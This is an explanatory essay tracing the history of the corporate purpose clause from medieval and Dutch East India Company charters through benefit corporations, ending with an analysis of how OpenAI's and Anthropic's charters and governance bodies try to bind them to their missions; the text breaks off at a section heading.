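# Elizabeth Pollman's history of the corporate purpose clause and what it implies for AI companies

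## What is a corporate purpose clause, and how did it become so general?

A corporate purpose clause is the part of a company's charter that states what the corporation exists to do. The founders file the charter, also called the certificate of incorporation, with the state, and it takes precedence over any other rules the company writes for itself. Most American companies now fill the clause with boilerplate that permits any lawful business. Rulers have granted charters for more than a thousand years, and for most of that time the clause named a specific purpose, such as a monastery's prayers or a fleet's trade with the Indies. Some companies, including the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic, have recently gone back to writing particular missions into their charters, so it again matters in practice what the clause used to do and how it became so general.

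Legal scholars have written little about the purpose clause, though they have written a great deal about what corporations are for. Elizabeth Pollman, who teaches corporate law at the University of Pennsylvania, is an exception. *The History and Revival of the Corporate Purpose Clause* (Pollman, 2021) traces the clause from medieval grants to the present and argues against the common view that it is a meaningless relic. She does not discuss AI companies. Her history relies on the work of other historians, some of whom complicate her account.

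### The legal basics

A corporation is a legal person, separate from the people who set it up. It can own property, sign contracts and sue in its own name, and it continues to exist when its members leave or die. Corporate ownership let a medieval church keep land that a bishop's heirs or lord might have taken at his death if he had owned it himself. But a corporation can't make its own decisions, so founders used the charter to settle who would decide on its behalf and for what purpose.

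Today, a board of directors makes a business corporation's decisions. Directors owe fiduciary duties, which require them to act with care and loyalty for those they serve. People have long argued about whom directors serve, and about shareholder primacy, the view that they should run a company chiefly for its shareholders' financial benefit. The case usually cited is *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1919), in which Michigan's Supreme Court declared that directors must use their powers "for the profit of the stockholders". The legal historian Harwell Wells (2025) argues in *Changing Corporate Purpose* that the court's position was not new and that American law has been broadly consistent with it for almost two centuries, though he acknowledges that some scholars disagree.

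People use the phrase "corporate purpose" both for the purpose clause, which states what a corporation may or must do, and for the shareholder primacy debate, which is about whose interests directors must put first. A company chartered to run a ferry has a narrow purpose clause whether its directors run the boats for the shareholders' profit or for the town's convenience. The two subjects can overlap, because founders may name beneficiaries as well as activities in the clause, as the founders of today's benefit corporations do.

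### What the early clauses did

Pollman argues that early purpose clauses both coordinated people in ventures that would outlast them and recorded what she calls a "collaboration" between private founders and the state.

Coordination mattered because the people in a corporation changed over time. Monks died, guildsmen retired and investors sold their stakes, but the founders' purpose stayed the same, and it limited what whoever was in charge could do with the property. Nothing else served this function, because courts and legislatures had not yet developed default rules for corporations. They also did not distinguish for-profit from non-profit corporations, so a newcomer had to learn from the charter what kind of enterprise it was.

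The bargain came out of special chartering. Under this old system, a ruler or legislature created each corporation by a separate act. Founders petitioned for the powers they wanted, and the ruler or legislature decided whether to grant them, on what terms and for what purposes. The charter often included the public justification for the grant.

Pollman's oldest example comes from the political scientist David Ciepley, who finds "the kernel of a purpose clause" in the 625 charter of the monastery of Rebais. The monks were to live together under the holy rule and to pray for the church, the king and the fatherland.

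The 1602 charter of the Dutch East India Company is far more elaborate. Merchants in Amsterdam, Zeeland and other regions had founded separate companies to trade with the East Indies, and the States General, the assembly that governed the Dutch provinces, invited them to merge. As translated in Reynders (2009), *A Translation of the Charter of the Dutch East India Company*, the charter has no single purpose clause. The preamble gives a purpose by tying the trade to the country's prosperity and the merger to the good of all residents who cared to invest. The States General give a purpose again when they grant the company its monopoly, "to the greater benefit of these United Provinces".

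Much of the rest of the charter consists of rules for getting rival towns to act together. The Amsterdam chamber had to provide half the money for each fleet, Zeeland a quarter, and the chambers of the Meuse and of North Holland an eighth each. A board of seventeen decided when to fit out ships, how many, and where to send them. Amsterdam held eight of the seats, one short of a majority, and the other regions took turns nominating the seventeenth member. When the board could not agree on something important, the States General decided. The company was to last twenty-one years, and any investor could withdraw his capital after ten.

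For those twenty-one years, only the company could sail from the provinces east of the Cape of Good Hope or through the Straits of Magellan. Anyone else who did so would lose their ship and cargo. The company could also make agreements with foreign princes in the name of the States General, build forts, keep soldiers and appoint judges. In return, it paid the States General 25,000 pounds, which the States General invested in the venture at the same risk as the other investors. The company's governors and soldiers swore loyalty to the state as well as to the company, and its fleet commanders had to report to the States General when they came home.

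A public purpose in a charter could cost private investors a good deal, so "collaboration" may be too gentle a word for this arrangement. *An admiralty for Asia* (Gelderblom, de Jong and Jonker, 2011) describes a charter that made the state the company's main principal, to the detriment of shareholders. Isaac le Maire, named in the charter as an Amsterdam director, and Willem Usselinx both protested that the board disregarded its investors. Neither changed how the company was run, because a strong military presence in Asia counted as a public interest.

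Colonists carried the practice to North America. The Philadelphia Contributionship, a mutual fire insurer, became the first American business corporation when it obtained its charter in 1768. Its founders wrote of both their own mutual security and "so great and publick a good as the insurance of houses". After the Revolution, state legislatures took over granting charters, and by 1800 the country had more than three hundred business corporations. The largest group was in transport, which included canals, turnpikes and bridges.

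It is unclear how public these purposes were. The historians Oscar and Mary Handlin, whom Pollman quotes, held that nobody got a charter without justifying it by the interests of the whole state. Wells agrees about the turnpikes and banks but, citing the economic historian Eric Hilt, adds that a fair number of early corporations had no more detailed purpose than economic growth, and that some were simply manufacturers. One of Pollman's own examples also suggests that some purposes were not very public. New York chartered the Albany Manufacturing Society in 1809 "for the laudable purposes" of making more cotton and wood goods, and the word "laudable" seems to be the main sign of a public interest.

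### Who enforced them

Courts enforced the early clauses through the doctrine of ultra vires (Latin for "beyond the powers"), which required a corporation to keep to the purposes in its charter. Shareholders could have a court void an act outside those purposes, and courts treated some such acts as void from the start.

The law professors Henry Hansmann and Mariana Pargendler argue, and Pollman agrees, that early shareholders had reason to object even to profitable ventures outside the company's purpose because they were often its customers. Merchants, farmers and landholders bought shares in a local turnpike or bank because they needed a turnpike or a bank, so the company was close to a consumer cooperative. With a narrow purpose they could enforce, shareholders knew what they were paying for. It also helped keep the service out of the hands of a competitor or monopolist who might raise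 the price or cut the supply.

The state had its own remedy, quo warranto ("by what authority"). If a corporation abused its privileges or neglected the business the legislature had created it to carry on, the state could go to court to revoke its charter. Hilt notes that states seldom did so because dissolving a company had dire consequences. Pollman calls quo warranto an imperfect remedy but a powerful last resort.

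The purpose clause let shareholders hold the company to the venture they had joined, and let the state hold it to the service the company had promised in return for a monopoly or the power to take land. This depended on both having a reason to enforce the clause, and over the nineteenth century both lost much of that reason.

### From one purpose to any lawful purpose

Legislatures originally granted corporate charters one at a time, which invited corruption because the privileges were valuable. Critics complained that corporations counted politicians among their shareholders, used those connections to win favours and block competitors, and helped parties entrench themselves. Legislatures eventually adopted general incorporation, which stopped politicians from trading in the privilege by letting anyone who met standard conditions form a corporation by filing a charter.

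States moved toward general incorporation gradually. Legislatures with little administrative capacity first adopted standard charter forms for turnpikes and manufacturers, mainly to avoid drafting each charter from scratch. In the early nineteenth century, some then passed general regulating acts, which set the same terms for a whole industry so that no firm could obtain a privilege its rivals lacked. Once the terms were standard, passing a special act to charter each company served little purpose.

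Hilt (2017), in *Corporation Law and the Shift toward Open Access*, searched every state's statutes up to 1860 and dates the first general incorporation act for manufacturers to New York in 1811. The act allowed only listed industries, capped each company's capital at $100,000 and its board at nine members, and limited each company to twenty years. Ohio, New Jersey and Illinois copied the act but later repealed their versions.

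Corruption alone does not easily explain these dates. Hilt connects the first acts to the trade restrictions before the War of 1812, when imports became scarce and states wanted their own factories. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How the Business of Privateering Contributed to the Evolution of Corporate Law* also treats early general incorporation as deliberate industrial policy, though it does not reject the usual account. Corruption better explains the much larger wave of acts that began in the mid-1840s, when Jacksonian Democrats campaigned against special privilege.

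Connecticut's act of 1837 listed manufacturing, mechanical, mining and quarrying businesses, then added "any other lawful business". By Hilt's reckoning, it was the first general incorporation act that neither restricted companies to listed industries nor limited their lifespan. But it still required shareholders to specify their own company's purpose "distinctly and definitely", and it forbade them to spend the company's funds on any other. Pollman also thinks the drafters probably did not mean to open up fields such as banking, which other statutes restricted.

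The purpose clause became general in two steps. States first stopped restricting which purposes founders could choose, and later stopped requiring them to choose one at all. During this shift, charters with long lists of permitted activities appeared. According to an essay on the history site Bunk, those lists turned the clause from "a statement of affirmative duty into a zone of liberty".

Founders wanted broader purpose clauses because their investors had changed. Hansmann and Pargendler argue that shareholders who were also customers gave way to shareholders who wanted a return. A farmer with shares in a turnpike cared that it remained a turnpike. An investor in a factory wanted profit, which they call "the fungible good par excellence", and had much less reason to mind where it came from. A narrow clause was mostly a nuisance to this kind of investor because it stopped managers from moving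 into a new line of business when the market shifted. Narrow clauses also led to lawsuits, in which courts parsed charters word by word and reached inconsistent results. This change in investors looks decisive, because corruption explains why states opened incorporation to everyone but not why shareholders let a protection lapse that they had once used.

Some large companies obtained general purposes before the statutes offered them. The Pennsylvania Railroad's charter covered only railroad transport inside Pennsylvania, but its managers wanted a national network. They spent years and a great deal of money building influence in the state legislature, which gave them, among other things, a charter for a holding company (a company that exists to own others) with general business purposes. Its original name, which the railroad historian Albert Churella calls "bland and innocuous", soon changed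 to the Southern Railway Security Company. Through it, the railroad bought lines in other states. The managers had escaped the limits of one special charter by obtaining another, using the kind of political influence that reformers hoped to eliminate.

Minnesota allowed incorporation for any lawful business in 1858, Oregon in 1862 and Nebraska in 1864. New York followed in 1875, with exceptions for banking, insurance and railroads, and New Jersey in 1876 with "any lawful business or purpose whatever". Pollman cites the legal scholar Susan Pace Hamill's judgment that this was the usual pattern by 1875. On Pollman's evidence, the purpose clause had lost most of its content before the competition between states that followed New Jersey's permissive laws of the late 1880s. The familiar account credits those laws and that competition with the change.

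Hilt's figures suggest an even earlier start. By 1860, twenty-seven of thirty-two states and organized territories had general acts, and only 11 percent of those acts listed the exact industries that companies could enter. (He looked at acts for manufacturers, so a missing list does not mean that founders could pick any business.) He also doubts that general incorporation always expanded access very much. The states that had passed no general act by 1860 had already been granting special charters freely, with 0.117 per hundred people by 1840, compared with 0.052 in the states that did pass one. Some general acts also excluded people by race. Georgia's applied to "free white citizens", and Maryland barred free Black people from forming corporations.

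As purpose clauses became more general, judges needed another standard for judging directors. Pollman describes how they stopped asking whether directors were faithfully pursuing the purpose in the charter and began asking whether they were pursuing the interests of the corporation and its shareholders. On this point she cites Ciepley, who argues that directors properly owe their duties to the corporation and its purposes, not to its stockholders. Wells dates loyalty to shareholders much earlier. In 1832, when legislatures still typically wrote narrow purposes into charters, a New York court was already describing directors as trustees and stockholders as the beneficiaries.

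The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. A director in 1832 could owe loyalty to the shareholders and still have no authority to take a canal company into banking. Once the clause no longer limited the business, the main constraint left on directors was loyalty to shareholders. The purpose still had to be lawful, and courts later based part of the directors' duty of good faith on that requirement.

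### Where companies stated their purposes instead

Pollman thinks the need for a stated purpose remained, but legal categories came to meet part of it. In 1874, Pennsylvania divided corporations into religious, for-profit and non-profit, so readers could learn from a corporation's category some of what they used to learn from its purpose clause. According to Pollman, the rest moved outside the business charter.

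Pollman's first example is the brand. When railroads joined distant markets, customers no longer knew the people who made their food, and names such as Heinz and Quaker Oats gave them something to trust. Pollman treats the brand as another point around which customers, employees and investors could coordinate. She acknowledges that it is a weak successor to the purpose clause, because it does not restrict what a company may do and creates no binding commitment.

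Philanthropy more closely matches the public half of the old bargain. By the 1870s the New York retailer R. H. Macy was assisting local social agencies, and other firms built clinics and recreation halls for their workers. But people disputed whether a company with limited charter powers could lawfully give money away. Rich industrialists often gave through separate non-profit corporations. The Rockefeller Foundation's 1913 charter committed it to "the well-being of mankind throughout the world", which is about as open-ended as "any lawful business", though its aim was charitable. The public purpose that a legislature would have written into the business's own charter a century earlier was now in the charter of a non-profit endowed by the business's founder.

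Managers, meanwhile, began to talk about purpose in public. Wells describes how AT&T, which had a near-monopoly on telephone service, advertised itself with pictures of linemen working in bad weather, and how executives in the 1920s began calling themselves trustees for the public. Their lawyers would have disagreed about whom they served, but for decades hardly anyone minded the discrepancy. Such statements were also easy to withdraw. In the early 1980s, the Business Roundtable, a lobbying group of large companies, announced that managers were expected to serve the public interest as well as profit. In 1997 it declared that the principal objective of a business was to generate returns for its owners. *Should Corporations Have a Purpose?* recounts that the group reversed itself again in August 2019 and said companies should benefit all stakeholders.

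The closest modern equivalent of the old clause is the mission statement, which declares a company's aims outside its charter. Business writers borrowed the word "mission" from religious and military use in the mid-twentieth century. By 1973 the management theorist Peter Drucker insisted that a business is defined by its mission, not its articles of incorporation, and in the 1980s mission statements became a routine part of corporate planning. Pollman takes their spread as a sign that people in a company still need a stated purpose to organise around. But researchers who studied the mission statements of American public companies found them full of "platitudes", with few measurable goals and little to distinguish one company from its competitors.

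Hobby Lobby, a chain of craft stores owned by five members of one family, shows how much a company's known purpose can differ from the one in its charter. The company runs full-page newspaper advertisements inviting readers to know Jesus, and its board has published a statement of purpose that commits it to "honoring the Lord in all we do". The purpose clause in its charter has seventeen paragraphs, which list the kinds of business it might enter and then add any other lawful business that would promote its interests. None of them mentions religion, and the board's statement is not binding.

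## What does Pollman think the purpose clause can still do?

Pollman argues that the clause still matters for two reasons. First, because a corporation's purpose must be lawful, directors have a duty to keep the company within the law. This applies to practically every American business corporation, including those with boilerplate clauses. The second reason applies only to benefit corporations, whose founders write a social purpose into the charter to give it legal weight.

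### Lawful purpose and the duty of good faith

States stopped asking founders to specify a company's business, but they still required it to be lawful. Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, allows a corporation to pursue "any lawful business or purposes". Under Pennsylvania's general incorporation act of 1836, the attorney general and the governor examined each certificate before a company could open, and the governor could refuse approval if he doubted that the enterprise was lawful. Incorporation is now a routine filing, so the lawfulness requirement would mean little if it applied only on the day the founders filed.

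Pollman next argues that the lawful-purpose requirement applies for as long as the company exists. The statutes typically refer to forming a corporation for a lawful purpose, but as she pointed out in *Corporate Disobedience* (2019), courts and commentators read them as imposing a continuing obligation to operate lawfully. The idea is old. The charter of the Massachusetts Bay Company, which ran most of New England for much of the seventeenth century, forbade it to make laws "repugnant" to England's. Even reformers who wanted to abolish the ultra vires doctrine kept this limit. Robert Stevens, who proposed a uniform act to do so in 1927, assumed that no corporation would have authority to commit acts "repugnant to law".

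Courts then extended the company's obligation to its directors, whose duty of good faith bars them from choosing to break the law, even if they believe the company or its shareholders would benefit. In most decisions, courts will not second-guess how a board weighs costs against gains. But a board may not choose to dump waste illegally because it expects to make a $10 million profit and pay only a $1 million fine.

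Directors must also try to find out whether the company is obeying the law. Delaware's Court of Chancery set out this duty of oversight in *Caremark* (1996) as part of the duty of care. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the state's Supreme Court placed it under the duty of loyalty. The change matters because a Delaware charter can shield directors from damages for breaching the duty of care but not the duty of loyalty. A board breaches the duty of loyalty if it makes no good-faith effort to set up a board-level system for monitoring and reporting on legal compliance.

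In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell claimed that the board had failed to set up its own food safety programme despite warning signs. The Delaware Supreme Court refused to dismiss the claim. Later that year, the Court of Chancery took a similarly critical look at the board of Clovis Oncology, a drug developer, over its clinical trial protocols. Pollman sees these cases as signs that the oversight doctrine finally has "some bite". Neither ruling found the directors liable, but companies had already spent years building compliance programmes in response to *Caremark*.

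Pollman examined the Delaware cases in *Corporate Oversight and Disobedience* (2019) and concluded that these duties serve a public function. In *The History and Revival of the Corporate Purpose Clause* she connects the duties to the early charters, in which legislatures used the purpose clause to direct a company toward building a road or a bridge. Courts now use the one word left from that clause, "lawful", to protect society from what directors might do for profit.

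The duty is real, but it is less clear that it depends on a clause in the charter. Michael Schaeftler argued in 1984 that states should stop requiring companies to include one. With ultra vires gone, the clause was supposed to define managers' authority, but he thought its connection to anything managers wanted to know was "tenuous at best". Pollman replies that people who call the clause meaningless overlook the requirement of lawfulness. Her reply is weaker against Schaeftler's proposal, because Delaware's lawfulness requirement is in its statute, and a legislature could keep it there without making every company repeat it. Companies would then no longer formally acknowledge that they hold their charters on the state's terms. That acknowledgement matters to Pollman's picture of a public–private collaboration, but losing it would probably not change the outcome of a case.

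*Marchand* can also be explained without the clause. The court reasoned that a company that makes only ice cream can thrive only if its customers trust that the ice cream is safe. In *Should Corporations Have a Purpose?*, law professors Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon treat the oversight cases as a matter of managers' loyalty, and a loyal director would care about food safety for the company's own sake. Pollman's account explains the ban on profitable lawbreaking better. Loyalty to shareholders alone would not obviously forbid a crime that made them richer, so the ban needs some other source, and the state's condition for granting charters is a plausible one.

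The duty to act lawfully covers only conduct that another law already forbids. It lets shareholders sue over illegality that regulators may have missed, but a board that causes harm lawfully does not breach it. Founders who want to commit a company to more than obeying the law have to write their own purpose clause.

### The benefit corporation

A benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter must include a public benefit among its purposes. Most states that offer the form have followed a model law drafted by B Lab, a non-profit that promotes the form. Under the model law, every benefit corporation has the same general purpose, a "material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". Founders may also add a specific benefit, such as improving human health or promoting the arts.

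Delaware's version, the public benefit corporation (PBC), must name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. The statute defines a public benefit as a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on people, communities or interests other than the stockholders as stockholders. The effect may be artistic, medical, religious, scientific or technological, among others. Directors must balance the stated benefit against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of others affected by the company's conduct. Pollman gives two apparent reasons for requiring a specific benefit. It gives the board something to focus on, as a "counterweight to the strong pull of shareholder primacy". It also gives investors notice of the public purposes they are paying for and some control over them, which is much the same protection that a nineteenth-century farmer with shares in a turnpike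 wanted.

Directors of ordinary companies can already choose to do a good deal for the public. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, the retailer Dick's Sporting Goods stopped selling guns in some of its stores. Its chief executive expected to lose a quarter of a billion dollars and said he did not care about the financial implications, though sales at those stores later rose. According to Fisch and Davidoff Solomon, no shareholder challenged the decision, and they doubt that a challenge could have succeeded. The law is stricter when control of a company is at stake. In *Revlon* (1986), a Delaware court held that a board selling control must get the best price for its stockholders. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), another refused to let the founders of craigslist use a takeover defence against a minority shareholder who wanted more profit. Outside such cases, a PBC's clause is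 useful mainly because it obliges future directors to do what sympathetic ones could already choose to do.

A mission statement can't create that obligation, so advocates of the form wanted the purpose in the charter. Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, once had the mission "to reimagine commerce in ways that build a more fulfilling and lasting world", but shortened it to "keep commerce human" while making other changes to improve its profits. Changing a charter, by contrast, takes formal action by both the board and the shareholders. Pollman also contrasts the charter with corporate philanthropy, because a company can easily cut its donations, while a benefit corporation has a continuing obligation to pursue its stated benefits. She thinks founders chose the purpose clause because they wanted a credible commitment that investors, employees and customers could coordinate around.

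The credibility of the commitment depends on the wording. A specific clause makes it easier to see whether directors are keeping to it, but harder for them to adapt when the business changes. The Pennsylvania Railroad spent years escaping a charter that confined it to one state. Pollman does not say where the balance should lie, and in 2021 she thought it remained to be seen whether benefit corporations could find it.

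So far, most seem to have chosen flexibility. Veeva, the first publicly traded company to convert to a PBC, committed to making the industries it serves "more productive" and to creating "high-quality employment opportunities". Fisch and Davidoff Solomon ask whose interests prevail if those of Veeva's customers and employees conflict, which the clause does not specify. In a separate study, which Pollman cites, they examined the most economically significant PBCs and found most of their purpose statements too vague "to be legally significant". This is not very surprising, since a strict clause would restrict the founders and investors who approve it, while much of the benefit would go to people who have no say in the drafting.

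Fisch and Davidoff Solomon conclude more broadly that purpose is useful as a voluntary tool, not as a way of making companies serve the public. A company that states its priorities helps people decide whether to deal with it and what protection to ask for. For example, a bank that wants to lend only to carbon-neutral businesses can look at a borrower's stated purpose and then write emissions limits into the loan. For this to work, the purpose has to be concrete enough to check, and abandoning it has to hurt the company. They expect that harm to come mostly from customers who stop buying and employees who leave. Executive pay and board composition would add pressure, and lawsuits would address only extreme departures.

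Fisch and Davidoff Solomon agree with Pollman that a stated purpose helps people coordinate and that most existing statements are too vague. They also accept that a company could make a legally enforceable commitment in its charter to put other interests ahead of shareholders', though they had found no company that had done so. They disagree with Pollman about how much the legal form adds. Her best reply is probably that a charter provision stays in force until someone formally changes it, whereas customers and employees enforce a purpose only while they are paying attention and care about it.

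### Why shareholders may still prevail

Two years later, Pollman gave a less hopeful account of such commitments in *Corporate Purpose* (2023), a handbook chapter written with the law professor Dorothy Lund. They describe the "duality" of corporate purpose. The law lets each company choose its purpose. Founders can incorporate to sell ice cream, cure a disease or do anything lawful, and no statute expressly requires companies to maximise shareholder value. But people also argue about purpose as if there were one answer for all corporations, and Lund and Pollman think the prevailing answer limits how individual companies can use their legal freedom.

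They trace the general argument to an exchange between two law professors, Adolf Berle and Merrick Dodd, in the early 1930s. Dodd wanted managers of large corporations to serve society as well as shareholders. Berle objected that nothing would make them do it, so loosening their duty to shareholders would leave them with enormous power and no one to answer to. Neither said much about companies that might want their own purpose. Dodd's view prevailed for several decades. But in the 1980s hostile takeovers threatened managers who neglected the share price, and by 2000 two leading scholars had announced a consensus that managers should answer to shareholders alone.

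Pollman's work on corporations' legal personhood rules out an argument some scholars make, that if a corporation is a person, it must have a person's moral obligations and therefore a social purpose. She has argued that the doctrine of personhood can't even settle which rights corporations have, and she writes in the 2021 article that a corporation has no purpose "as a matter of natural law", so people have to give it one. The legal scholar Paul Miller draws a similar distinction in the *Research Handbook on Corporate Purpose and Personhood* (2021), which Pollman edited with Robert Thompson. He separates the wide freedom the law gives people to choose a corporation's purpose from claims about what business corporations in general are for.

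Lund and Pollman expect shareholders to win most conflicts between a company's own purpose and the general norm. Shareholders elect the directors and vote on mergers, and even in a benefit corporation only they can sue over a breach of duty. Large institutional investors have also built the norm into everyday corporate governance. Lund and Pollman grant that founders might help protect a social purpose by using the PBC form, a second class of shares with extra votes, or a poison pill (a device that makes a hostile takeover ruinously expensive). But they think pressure from shareholders and capital markets remains a powerful force for shareholder primacy, particularly in public companies. This force "can reshape such a purpose", they write in *The Duality of Corporate Purpose*, their CLS Blue Sky Blog summary of the chapter.

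Their examples don't quite establish this. In a hypothetical one, General Motors puts customers and the environment first, and its large shareholders remind managers about long-term value. They also describe how Cadbury's shareholders approved a takeover by Kraft despite widespread public objection in Britain, after which Kraft quickly closed some of the factories. But they don't suggest that Cadbury's purpose had any special legal protection, and Etsy, which they also mention, changed a mission statement. These examples all involve unprotected purposes, so the claim about protected ones rests mainly on who holds the votes.

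Ben & Jerry's is a harder case. Its original charter was about making and selling ice cream. When Unilever bought it in 2000, Ben & Jerry's adopted a clause permitting any lawful activity, along with a long mission statement about meeting human needs and eliminating injustice. Pollman reported in 2021 that it was still pursuing this mission as a subsidiary. Fortune (2026) has since reported that Ben & Jerry's accused Unilever of dismissing the subsidiary's chief executive, David Stever, for supporting its political activism. The magazine counts only three for-profit companies that have ever given guardians of a mission the power to override investors, and says that one of them "ended in spectacular failure".

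The 2023 chapter qualifies what Pollman wrote about benefit corporations in 2021. She had already said that charters can be changed and that the success of the form was uncertain, but she saw the need for shareholder approval as a strength because it makes a charter harder to change than a mission statement. If she and Lund are right, the shareholders whose approval protects the clause are also the people most likely to want it changed. This doesn't affect her argument about good faith, because shareholders can't authorise directors to break the law.

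Searches in December 2026 found no public statement by Pollman about OpenAI, Anthropic or the corporate form of AI companies. Fried and Reiter (2026) thank her in the acknowledgements of *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. Weiss (2026), who also thanks her, argues that outsiders appointed to protect a startup's mission often lack the leverage or expertise to stand up to its entrepreneurs and investors. Lévesque (2026), in *Coming Soon*, compares the structures of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with what the companies have done. She concludes that structure alone does not hold them to their missions and that the prospect of going public adds to the financial pressure. Both conclusions fit what Lund and Pollman expected.

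The pressure can also come from suppliers and employees. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he was back within days. The *Harvard Law Review*'s *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* (2025) attributes his return to Microsoft, an investor and supplier, and to a workforce that OpenAI could not replace. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon had counted on employees to threaten to leave if a company abandoned its purpose. OpenAI's employees used that kind of leverage against the board responsible for the mission.

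## What have OpenAI and Anthropic written into their charters?

Both companies have rewritten their charters since Altman's return. OpenAI reorganised its business as a PBC in October 2025, and Anthropic adopted a new charter in November 2026, when it first sold shares to the public. Each charter states the company's purpose in a line or two and devotes much more text to who chooses the directors, who can remove them, and who must agree before the purpose can change.

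### OpenAI's mission and its safety clause

The certificate that OpenAI filed in Delaware on 8 December 2015 created a non-stock corporation, a nonprofit without shareholders. It gave the company a fairly concrete purpose: to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology and to open-source that technology where applicable. OpenAI later adopted a broader purpose, which Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". The letter came from former employees and outside advocates who opposed OpenAI's restructuring. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a loose term for AI that could do most of the work people do.

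The group stresses that building AGI is not OpenAI's mission. In principle, OpenAI could serve its mission by helping someone else build AGI safely. In its Charter, a 2018 policy statement, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before it does.

From 2019, OpenAI's nonprofit ran the business through a subsidiary it controlled, and the mission came ahead of profit in every decision. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed replacing this structure with an ordinary public benefit corporation (PBC) and a separate nonprofit that would do charitable work in health care, education and science. The plan could go ahead only if the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it filed its charter, did not object. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring*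 (2025), the attorneys general obtained twenty concessions before agreeing not to object. OpenAI filed the charter of OpenAI Group PBC on 28 October 2025.

One concession was that the PBC would have the same mission as the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. Another limited what its directors may consider. A PBC's directors normally balance the public benefit against the shareholders' interests, but the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) required a provision in OpenAI's charter under which directors must consider only the mission on "safety and security issues", not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". Unlike nineteenth-century purpose clauses, which limited what a company could do, this provision, in Article III of the charter, limits the reasons its directors may act on.

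The clause's reach depends on what counts as safety and security. The memorandum includes every decision of the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, but Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it reads the phrase. The clause surely covers delaying the release of a dangerous model, but it may not cover lobbying against a safety law, and the group regretted in 2025 that the clause did not mention lobbying. On all other matters, OpenAI's directors balance the mission against other interests, so the mission takes priority in fewer decisions than it did before 2025.

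Fortune (2026) counted six changes to OpenAI's mission statement in nine years of the nonprofit's tax filings, the last of which, in the 2025 form, removed every reference to safety. That same year, the PBC's charter, which unlike the mission statement binds the directors, acquired its safety clause.

### Who controls OpenAI's board

The Foundation holds Class N shares, which give it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and the power to remove them. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, could therefore write in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the nonprofit "remains in control". But the other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months.

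This power is hard to use. The Foundation owned 26 percent of the stock after the restructuring. If it voted against a removal, holders of about nine-tenths of the remaining stock would have to vote in favor. Even then, the Foundation would choose the replacement. Removal would become easier if the Foundation's stake were diluted.

The overlap between the two boards looks like a bigger weakness. When the restructuring closed, every director of the nonprofit except Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, also sat on the PBC's board. Not For Private Gain argues that the Foundation's power over appointments means very little if those directors turn out to be loyal mainly to the PBC. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a requirement that, within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including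 Kolter, not sit on the PBC's board. Directors who serve on both must take annual training in their separate duties.

Some of OpenAI's strongest terms are outside its corporate charter. The Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's right to approve the PBC's safety decisions comes from a contract between the PBC and the nonprofit, and an unpublished board resolution of September 2024 sets out its authority. The PBC also agreed to publish the OpenAI Charter as the principles it will use to carry out the mission. Not For Private Gain considers this agreement a real improvement, but says the Charter's promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it would bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it isn't.

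The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission in Article III, sell the company or create new shares with the right to vote on directors. The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a new mission, a change of control or a move of headquarters out of the state. The attorney general can hire experts to review the proposal at the Foundation's expense. The notice gives the state time to go to court but doesn't give it a veto.

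All the Foundation's rights last only as long as it holds the Class N shares, and under the memorandum its board decides whether to give up those shares. Giving them up would presumably count as a change of control and so require notice. OpenAI is reportedly planning a share offering for 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the Foundation's powers will survive.

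### Anthropic's public benefit and the Trust

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start, so its charter has always had to name a public benefit. In 2021 this was to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's cultural, social and technological improvement. By 2023 the company had changed the ending to "for the long-term benefit of humanity", as given in Morley, Berger and Simmerman's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The earlier wording was more specific about the kinds of improvement the founders had in mind. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with regulators on 26 October before selling shares, keeps the substance of the newer wording.

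Anthropic's clause names an activity, developing advanced AI, while OpenAI's does not. This would make it harder for Anthropic to argue that its charter required it to stop, though "responsibly" leaves room for delay. OpenAI's charter excludes stockholders' interests from safety decisions, but Anthropic's directors have the usual PBC balancing duty, which, as Anthropic describes it, still includes those interests.

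Anthropic relies more on who chooses its directors. Morley and colleagues, who helped design the Long-Term Benefit Trust as the company's outside lawyers, explain that it is a "purpose trust", run to achieve an aim rather than to benefit particular people. Its aim mirrors the company's, so the trustees are also supposed to see that Anthropic combines profit with its mission. The OpenAI Foundation's directors, by contrast, owe their duties to the mission and the public.

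In 2023 the Trust could elect one of five directors, and that number was set to rise to three as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. It can now elect four of seven. Anthropic picked the first trustees, and since then the trustees have appointed their own successors, for one-year terms renewable without limit. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists four trustees: the global health executive Neil Shah, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks this looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that the trustees have no say in daily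 management or strategy. They therefore depend on the directors they pick.

### The founders' share

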